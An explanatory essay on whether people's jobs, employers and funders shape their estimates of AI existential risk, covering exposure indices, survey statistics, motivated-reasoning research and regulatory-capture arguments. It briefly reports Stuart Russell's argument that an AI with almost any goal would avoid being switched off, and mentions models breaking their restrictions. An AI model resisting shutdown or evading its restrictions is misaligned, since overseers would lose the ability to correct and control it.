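# Do People's Jobs and Funding Predict How They Judge AI Risk?

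## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An existential catastrophe means human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Its probability is informally called p(doom). Because the gap is so wide among people who know the same technology, many participants in the debate look for an explanation in who pays whom, and each camp accuses the other of holding opinions it is paid to hold.

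Critics accuse people who warn about AI of using fear to sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous share offerings, and that a machine able to end civilisation also sounds able to do routine work such as answering customers' email. Richard Seymour argues more harshly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders' warnings amount to a demand for investment and distract from damage AI already does. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks all such theories are false, but he lists them fairly in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He says the most popular is regulatory capture, the idea that governments may let only a few well-connected companies build AI if it is too dangerous for ordinary firms. A political version of the charge concerns donors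 instead of AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors support much AI safety research, for promoting "doom".

Part of the charge against people who dismiss the warnings comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he played down his colleagues' arguments for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He adds that shareholders and profit now constrain the heads of the big AI companies, who talk about the danger but keep racing anyway.

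Critics accuse the same executives of exaggerating the danger of AI in order to sell it and of neglecting the danger for the same reason. If a financial interest could explain either opinion, it can't predict which one someone will hold until we specify whose opinion it should affect, in which direction, and about which danger.

### Exposure, employment and funding

Talk of a person's "interest" in AI conflates three facts about their work. Occupational exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not the worker loses the job. Industry employment means working for a company that develops or sells AI. Funding concerns who pays for someone's work and whether the payer has a stake in its conclusions.

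A freelance translator has high exposure and no tie to the industry. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models. An engineer at one of them has high exposure and an industry salary, and often shares as well. A cook in the same company's canteen also has an industry salary but almost no exposure. A safety researcher on a grant may never have worked for an AI company, but depends on a funder who usually cares a lot about the answer. One example is LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build safer AI. Fortune (2025) reported that its first $30 million came from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Both had supported work on AI risk before. Bengio writes that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million by October 2026. A government's stake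 in the answer is harder to identify than a campaigning charity's.

People also move between these positions, which helps to separate the effect of exposure from the effects of employer and income. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. His employer and source of income changed, but his daily tasks, and so his exposure, presumably changed little. If people's views shift after such a move, exposure is unlikely to be the cause.

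### How researchers measure exposure

Industry employment is a matter of record, but exposure has to be measured. The most widely used measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which starts from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 labeled each task by whether access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. A task is labeled E1 if a chatbot alone would save that much time, E2 if the saving would require extra software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise.

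An occupation's score follows from the shares of its tasks under each label. The strictest version, called α, counts only E1. The most generous, ζ, adds E1 and E2. The one in general use, β, gives E2 tasks half weight:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

A job with ten equally important tasks, two of them E1, four E2 and four E0, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. The headline figure depends heavily on which measure is used. By the human ratings, 3% of American workers have more than half their tasks exposed under α, the strict measure, and 49% do under ζ, the generous one. The figure most people quote, 19%, uses β.

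In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) scored abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET also describes each occupation as a mixture of 52 human abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness. Felten and colleagues used crowd-sourced scores for how closely each ability relates to each of ten AI applications, including translation, image recognition and language modelling. Their 2023 index uses only the scores for language modelling. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent and important each ability is in that occupation. Telemarketers ranked highest, followed by university teachers of literature, languages, history, law and philosophy.

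Neither index distinguishes between AI helping workers and AI replacing them. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and Felten and colleagues chose the word because it is neutral between the two. They give the example of a telemarketer. A language model might listen to the customer and suggest better lines to the human caller, or it might make the call itself. The exposure score is the same in both cases, but the telemarketer would benefit from the first and be harmed by the second. So a high score means that AI is likely to raise or lower a worker's income, but not that the worker has a reason to fear AI.

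The scores are also inconsistent with one another. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models. Mean exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on the model, and the ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. The review also covers a comparison by Frank and colleagues of a decade of indices, which correlate weakly and sometimes negatively. *Follow the money* (2024), which builds an index from what AI start-ups are developing, suggests one reason. Judges and high school teachers rank high on the ability-based index of Felten and colleagues but low on this one, because a job can require abilities that AI imitates well even if no company is building a product to do that job.

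Noise in a measure of exposure tends to hide real relationships, so a poll showing no link between exposure and worry is weaker evidence than it seems. If a poll does show a link, researchers should check that it holds with a different exposure index.

### Which harm, and by when

"AI risk" covers at least four outcomes: losing one's own job, harm to society such as mass unemployment or widespread false information, a catastrophe that kills very many people, and extinction. Good surveys measure these separately. For instance, *Workers’ views on the risk of AI to their jobs* (Kochhar, 2023) reports that the Pew Research Center asked American workers how AI in the workplace would affect them personally and, in a separate question, how it would affect the US economy.

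There is no reason to expect one predictor to work for all four. Being a translator affects someone's chance of losing work, but not their chance of dying if everybody dies. Exposure could therefore predict fear for one's own job quite well, simply because people know how exposed their jobs are, without predicting beliefs about extinction. It might also predict both for a reason unrelated to self-interest. Someone who uses AI all day and sees it improve may come to expect very capable systems, which make both unemployment and loss of control look more likely. A specialist in infectious disease may rate an engineered pandemic as a serious possibility while believing that it would not kill everyone.

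Even questions about the worst case cover different outcomes. A large 2024 survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who finds extinction far-fetched but permanent rule by machines quite plausible can therefore give a high number. It matters just as much whether an estimate is conditional. Christiano has spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level, which assumes that AI gets there. Somebody who agreed with him but gave human-level AI only a 60% chance of arriving this century would put the overall risk from that source at about 30%.

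Questions about attitudes are different because they don't involve estimating a probability. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think a 2% risk deserves a great deal of concern and also think that people who put it at 50% are overstating it.

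### Why means and medians diverge

A risk estimate is a stated probability or rating of harm, and surveys have to summarize hundreds of them in one figure. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. For probabilities of catastrophe, the mean can be much higher than the median, because many answers are close to zero while a few approach 100%.

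Suppose nine people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 8, 50 and 99%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19%. Without the 99% answer, the mean drops to 9%, but the median drops only to 3.5%. The better summary depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical respondent and doesn't reflect how extreme the extreme answers are. The mean includes the alarmed minority's answers at face value, along with any 50% from someone who wrote it because they had no idea.

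Means can mislead in comparisons between professions, because a few extreme answers can shift a small group's mean. In a group of ten, a single answer of 99% adds nearly ten points to the mean, so two such answers can create an apparent difference between professions. Comparing one group's mean with another's median can also show a difference even when both groups gave the same answers. Some reports instead give the share of respondents who put the risk at or above a threshold, such as 10%. If that share is over half, the median is at least 10%, but the mean could be almost anything above 5%.

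Averages of either kind also don't show how much the members of a group disagree. Two professions can differ by five points on average while the members of each range from zero to near certainty. In that case, knowing a person's profession helps very little in predicting their view, even if the difference in averages is well established.

### Motivated reasoning

Calling someone's opinion bought can mean that they are saying something they do not believe, as a salesman might. The more interesting possibility is that they do believe it, partly because of their interests.

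Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the standard account, distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer. Both goals work by influencing which memories, rules and methods the person uses. Someone who hopes to do well at university remembers past successes more readily than failures, comes up with reasons why their character suits academic work, and feels that the evidence has persuaded them.

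On this account, people need a case that would convince a neutral observer before they can believe what they want. When they cannot build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. They do not notice that their search for reasons was one-sided, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

Bengio's description of his own past closely fits motivated reasoning. He recalls telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find the fixes in time, rather than that AI was harmless. These are respectable arguments that many people without his stake have also made. His account calls for some caution. If people do not notice motivated reasoning while they are doing it, their later reports of it are reconstructions, and Bengio, who now recruits for a safety laboratory, has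 some reason to remember his old opinion as a failing.

The account suggests that directional goals have the most room to bias judgement when the evidence supports several defensible answers, as it does for the probability of an event with no precedent. Accuracy goals can reduce this bias. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on stereotypes and anchored less on arbitrary starting numbers when they estimated probabilities. In some of these studies, telling people they would have to justify their judgements helped only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Respondents to an anonymous survey about extinction don't expect to justify their answers to anyone, but they also have no reason to tailor them to impress customers.

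### What a correlation or a motive can establish

If a well-run survey found that people at AI companies give lower risk estimates than everyone else, the result would not show that their salaries caused the difference. Kunda recounts a similar dispute in psychology, where critics in the 1970s showed that they could explain every supposed demonstration of self-serving belief without any motive. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. Likewise, an engineer who has watched models fail all week has different evidence from a philosopher who has not, and may be less worried for that reason alone.

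Views can also influence jobs, when people choose or leave work because of what they already think (a selection effect). Alexander gives an example from among those who warn about AI risk. In October 2013, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Anthropic's share price therefore cannot have caused his original opinion, but it could have helped to maintain it or shaped what he thinks should be done about the risk.

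A randomized experiment would show whether jobs and funding affect how people judge AI risk, but researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs at companies such as OpenAI. The next best evidence comes from following the same people before and after they change employers, or from comparing people who do similar work for different employers or funders. Finding no correlation would not rule out an effect, because an industry salary might lead some employees to play up the danger and others to play it down, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

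Proving that someone has a motive for a belief would not settle whether the belief is true. Serazio grants in his own attack that the risks can be real and the warnings can also be advertising. A motive should affect how much weight we give someone's word. For example, a listener might give some danger a 10% chance of being real. A company would issue a warning nine times in ten if the danger were real, and eight times in ten if it were not, because warnings are good for business. That warning should move the listener to about 11%. A researcher with nothing to sell would also warn nine times in ten if the danger were real, but only three times in ten if it were not, so the researcher's warning should move the listener to 25%. Learning about the company's motive should move the listener back towards their original 10%, but it gives them no reason to go to zero. The same arithmetic applies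 to reassurance from people who profit when the public stays calm.

Arguments and data depend less on trust because other people can check them. Three of the four people who wrote *GPTs are GPTs* worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the idea that language models will transform most jobs. That was a good reason to scrutinize the exposure scores. But Eloundou and colleagues had published their rubric, so others could run it again. This revealed that the result changes a lot depending on which model does the rating, a flaw that would have been there whoever had paid for the work.

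## The view that professional interest leads people to dismiss AI risk

The novelist Upton Sinclair remarked that "it is difficult to get a man to understand something" if his salary depends on not understanding it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, applies the remark to people who develop AI. If AI turned out to be unsafe and governments stepped in, he writes, a developer could lose their career, reputation, research funding, stock options and future opportunities. He calls the resulting conflict of interest "unquestionable".

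Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, so he is not neutral about which side fails to understand the issue. Even so, he describes sceptics as intelligent and ethical, and he lists conflict of interest last among six explanations for their views. The others include ignorance of the literature and exposure only to weak versions of the argument.

### How work could affect judgement

Pay is the most obvious influence. In September 2026 Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Staff who own shares have a lot to lose if development stops. But one engineer's private opinion doesn't move the share price, so a gloomy opinion may not hurt the engineer financially. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, still works there although he publicly puts the odds of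 human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A high estimate threatens someone's income when it makes them feel obliged to resign or to support a law that would slow the company down. People who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to think the danger is small. They could also decide the danger is large but their employer will handle it better than its rivals would.

A second influence is the discomfort of thinking that one's own work does harm. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), says that he read a draft of a 2019 book on losing control of AI and understood its argument, but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in 2022, he first looked for its failures. Over the following months he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries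 to between 5 and 20 years. He later told TIME that the experience was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

Money explains little of Bengio's change of mind, since he was an academic before and after it. The timing also fits the simpler explanation that he was persuaded by surprising new evidence. He already knew the argument in 2019, but he thought then that human-level AI was far away, which alone would have made the argument seem less urgent.

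Loyalty to colleagues could lead people to dismiss AI risk even if they own no shares in AI companies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), complains that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". He cites a report from AI100, a group of AI researchers, which said superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The report gave no argument for this. Russell compares it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspects tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looks like an attack.

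A financial motive explains this example poorly, because researchers who raise money on the promise of AI gain little by calling its main goal impossible. Loyalty or an academic's fear of ridicule would explain it better. But the AI100 panel began its sentence by contrasting reality with the movies, so it may only have wanted to correct how films portray AI.

Fear of regulation gives companies and researchers a reason to play down the danger. Yampolskiy thinks developers reasonably worry that a first concession could lead to extra safety costs, then to a moratorium like the one on human cloning, and perhaps to a ban. He reports that after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, some senior researchers, worried about its effect on funding for AI research, contacted the people who wrote it. This is better evidence of what researchers want others to publish than of what they believe, since someone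 who privately expects a disaster could also fear a ban.

Outside the companies, professional pride may have a similar effect. Yampolskiy quotes Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, who suggests that superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth and that some may reject even true information about it for that reason. A translator who has spent thirty years on a skill may not want to hear that a machine has matched it. Such pride would first lower the translator's opinion of what AI can do, which would then make AI seem harmless.

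However, the same threat could make people more afraid. Russell quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who argued that people fear new technology because they don't know what it will do to "our sense of self and our livelihoods". Baum and Etzioni both start from wounded pride but predict opposite reactions, so we can't tell from pride alone whether a threatened professional will dismiss AI risk or fear it.

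### Experiments on self-serving judgement

The best evidence that interests can distort sincere judgements comes from simulated lawsuits. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of these experiments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read the same case materials as a judge and predicted how much the judge had awarded the plaintiff. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

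*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a follow-up in more detail. Forty-nine pairs of business students read 27 pages on a collision between a motorcycle and a car, for which the plaintiff wanted $100,000. The students earned money or course credit if their prediction came close to the judge's real award, which was $30,560. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

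Half the pairs, roughly, went straight to bargaining. The rest first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |

The gap in the first group was about 70% of the actual award. Across both groups, the gap averaged $41,800 for pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 for pairs that settled.

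The students probably weren't lying, because misreporting their predictions would have reduced their reward. Greater knowledge or self-selection can't explain the gap either, since both sides had the same file and were assigned their roles at random. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, which fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias did not reduce it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves, much as each camp in the AI debate does.

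Professionals show the bias too. Babcock and Loewenstein found it in a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law review article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, describes research that is an even closer parallel to AI because it involved trained experts estimating a danger. Psychologists assessed how dangerous criminal defendants were. Given the same facts, those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had.

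If a salary from an AI company halved a person's estimate of AI risk, roughly as the defendant's role did to the predicted award, an engineer who would have said 10% as an outsider would say 5%. That difference matters for policy, but it is much smaller than the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The bias could be larger for AI, because the students had a concrete file, a reward for accuracy and a question with a known answer, while nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward its accuracy. It could also be smaller, because the students' task was to win for one side, whereas most engineers are paid to make a product work and aren't asked to argue that it is safe.

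### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Holders of this view often point to older industries. In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss research that could lead the government to curb smoking. Kayser-Bril (2026) recounts in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the historian Naomi Oreskes traces the same methods from tobacco to fossil fuels: creating uncertainty, funding fake experts and shifting the blame to individuals.

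The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *October Newsletter* introduces a paper by Baum on whether people might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation or protect research funding. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, compared the AI industry to the tobacco industry at a conference in August 2026. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, quotes him as saying that "all industries would like not to be regulated" and that tobacco was no exception. Hinton added that the AI industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation works like a car's brakes, when it is more like the steering wheel.

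The comparison mixes an accusation of lying with one of sincere misunderstanding. Yampolskiy writes that oil companies dismissed concerns about the climate "despite knowing better", while the man Sinclair describes really does fail to understand. Internal company documents could prove that a company lied, but they would provide little evidence about whether someone sincerely misunderstood.

The evidence also differs. The cigarette executives were responding to scientific findings about a product that people already used, while nobody can yet study superintelligence that way. Yampolskiy partly accepts this point. He reserves the word "denial" mainly for people who reject the risks of existing systems, and says "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future ones.

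The biggest problem for the comparison with cigarette companies is that they spent years assuring customers that smoking was safe, while several AI company leaders state the risk themselves. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 25%, though his figure covers things going very badly, not only extinction. According to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Sam Altman of OpenAI once put the risk of extinction at about 2% and later called it "big enough to take seriously". Smith compares this to a door-to-door salesman mentioning that his microwaves might wipe out humanity. Kayser-Bril, a critic of the AI companies, concludes that they are doing something "radically different" by publicising future risks.

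A defender of the view could answer that interest lowered these numbers without bringing them to zero, so that Amodei would say 40% if he worked in another industry, but nobody can check that. A defender could also use Yampolskiy's idea of implicit denial, in which people accept that a risk is real but don't act on it. An executive who talks about a 25% chance of disaster and keeps building would qualify. But if reassurance and warning both count as denial, no statement by an executive could ever count against the theory. It is safer to say that the tobacco comparison fits some companies and not others. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook both have fortunes tied to AI, but they talk about its dangers very differently. Zuckerberg has said that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses.

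### Sceptics without a financial stake

Many people who dismiss AI risk have no obvious financial reason to do so. Russell's targets include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Yampolskiy's include Michael Shermer, who founded *Skeptic* magazine. Yampolskiy attributes Shermer's view to his occupation too, arguing that members of sceptics' organisations are professionally inclined to question everything. That may be true, but a critic who looks hard enough can find a professional motive for almost anyone.

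Pinker also made much the same argument as Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook. Both said that an AI would have no drive to dominate or preserve itself unless its designers put one in. Pinker, a psychologist, found this convincing without an AI salary, so LeCun could have found it convincing without one too. Russell replies to both that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how real AI systems come to have goals, not on LeCun's employer.

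Shermer's own argument is that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events, any one of which might not happen. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five happening is about 17%. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a particular scenario, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger altogether, since 17% is still a lot. There may also be many such chains, and Yampolskiy points out a short one, in which somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose.

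### What the view predicts

If professional interest leads people to dismiss AI risk, staff at AI companies should give lower risk estimates than outsiders who know as much about the technology. The gap should be widest for employees whose wealth is mostly in company shares, and grow as those shares gain value. Safety researchers at the same companies are a special case, because their jobs depend partly on the danger being real.

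Estimates of AI risk should also fall when people join a company and rise after they leave and sell their shares. They should change little when someone moves to a rival AI company. The timing of these changes would help show which mechanism is responsible. If it is pay, estimates should rise soon after the pay stops. If it is discomfort about one's life's work, resigning may not change estimates much, because the person has still done the work. If it is loyalty, the effect may last as long as the friendships do.

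Some individual cases don't fit this view. Paul Christiano long believed that people could make AI safe, but in September 2026 he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave the warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. One person proves little about an average, and safety jobs are the least likely to reward complacency. Still, the simple version of the theory would not lead us to expect such a warning from someone joining OpenAI.

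Public statements are a poor test because people who leave may just feel freer to talk. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that month that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said many of his colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everybody. If they are right, those researchers' estimates were already high while the companies were paying them, and leaving changed only what they said in public. Any comparison of people's views before and after they leave should therefore use anonymous estimates.

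Researchers could run a simpler test based on the lawsuit experiments. They could ask a random half of a company's staff to write down the weakest points in their own view of AI risk before giving a numerical estimate of the risk. If professional interest is lowering the staff's estimates, that half should give higher estimates than the other half.

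## The view that professional interest leads people to exaggerate AI risk

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Others who dismiss the warnings make similar accusations about different people, so an argument that discredits an executive's warning may not apply to a professor's. Some think AI companies use warnings to advertise their products. Some think large companies want rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Others suspect that safety researchers need the danger to be large to justify their careers, or that workers call AI dangerous because it threatens their jobs.

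### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product will transform humanity has accepted the seller's account of how powerful it is. Vinsel was writing about critics of technology in general, but in Jacobin, Seymour applies the idea to insiders such as Coxon and Hubinger.

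Seymour doesn't doubt that both men mean what they say. He thinks their fear justifies their work, because if conscientious people don't build AI, worse people will. Serazio likewise calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". This is the most defensible version of the argument because it doesn't require anyone to lie. But it explains less about why people give the warnings, since a warning can help sales without being made for that reason.

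Some people who advise investors think the warnings help AI companies sell shares. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts about the warnings shortly before Anthropic's share offering. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that if AI is an existential threat, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Singh said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company pitches its shares to investors. An S&P analyst said no when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse.

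In a discussion summarised in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec argued that nobody would worry about losing control of a weak model, so each report of a model breaking its restrictions is also an unintended boast about its abilities. The timing of companies' warnings adds to the suspicion. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for share offerings within the same fortnight. However, these companies release models and raise money so often that almost any warning they gave in 2026 would have come close to one or the other.

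HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* describes an older case, in which Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of DeepMind, talked openly about existential danger while successfully seeking money from investors such as Peter Thiel. The danger didn't put these investors off, but to know whether it attracted them, we would need to compare DeepMind with similar start-ups whose founders didn't mention it.

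Vanity, like money, could lead people to exaggerate AI risk. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." An engineer who fears having built something terrible also gets to feel important, and this could apply even to someone who owns no shares.

Some of the best evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising comes from LeCun, who thinks they are exaggerated. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Fortune (2026) reports a complaint that Amodei's warnings have worsened public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. Peck also found investors who feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake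 in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. An executive's statement that a product could be lethal would also be useful to anyone who later sued the company.

Companies also have less frightening ways to promote their AI. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Two days later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. The announcement advertised the model's power without mentioning extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

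A defender of the theory can answer that companies aim their talk of extinction at investors and governments, not at the households that see their commercials. That is plausible, but it narrows the theory to people with something to sell to investors, mainly executives, founders and staff with shares. It fits badly with people who leave before their shares pay out. Alexander notes that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity, and that Coxon probably gave up millions. The theory also can't explain academics who were worried before there was an AI industry to advertise.

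### Rules that burden smaller rivals

The accusation of regulatory capture relies on a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, while he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to conspire or even like each other. The bootleggers couldn't have asked for such a law on their own behalf, but the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

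Yandle saw this as a very old pattern. *Bootleggers and Baptists* mentions that London's weavers got protection for their trade written into Magna Carta. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

Andreessen, a venture capitalist, changed the example to national Prohibition in the 1920s and applied the theory to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone may copy and modify. He expects the bootleggers to win. He cites as a precedent the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to rein in banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

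A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. If the law required a $10 million safety test for each model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on each test, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue couldn't afford one. Rules could also disadvantage developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If a regulator required developers to be able to monitor or withdraw a model, a company that kept its model on its own servers could comply, but one that had published the weights could not.

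In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source (LinuxInsider, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). The Conversation had already pointed to a motive that year. It cited a memo, apparently leaked from Google, warning that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing".

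LeCun's version is the most personal. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei has always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". LeCun traces this to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, when Amodei was a vice president there. OpenAI at first released only a reduced version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text.

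That fear looks exaggerated in hindsight. According to 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), Cornell researchers rated the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The medium-sized version that OpenAI released in August scored 6.72 and the full version 6.91, so holding back the full version can't have protected people much. This shows that OpenAI was too cautious, not that Amodei wanted a legal monopoly. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial language model for a monopoly to protect.

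Anthropic denies the charge. Faisal quotes a July 2026 post in which Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It wants compulsory safety testing for sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against competitors who train on the outputs of other companies' models. The denial doesn't settle the matter, because Yandle's bootleggers didn't need a permanent ban on alcohol, only a law that hurt their competitors more than it hurt them. All three policies would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors, but someone honestly afraid of uncontrolled AI would also ask for them, so we can't infer the company's motive from the policies it supports.

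Lobbying is more informative, and much of it is evidence against the theory. In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties only on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. The bill spared their smallest competitors, so they had no reason to support it if they wanted regulation that hurt only their competitors. But according to the theory, companies use fear to obtain rules, and these companies opposed rules that people had proposed out of fear. Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

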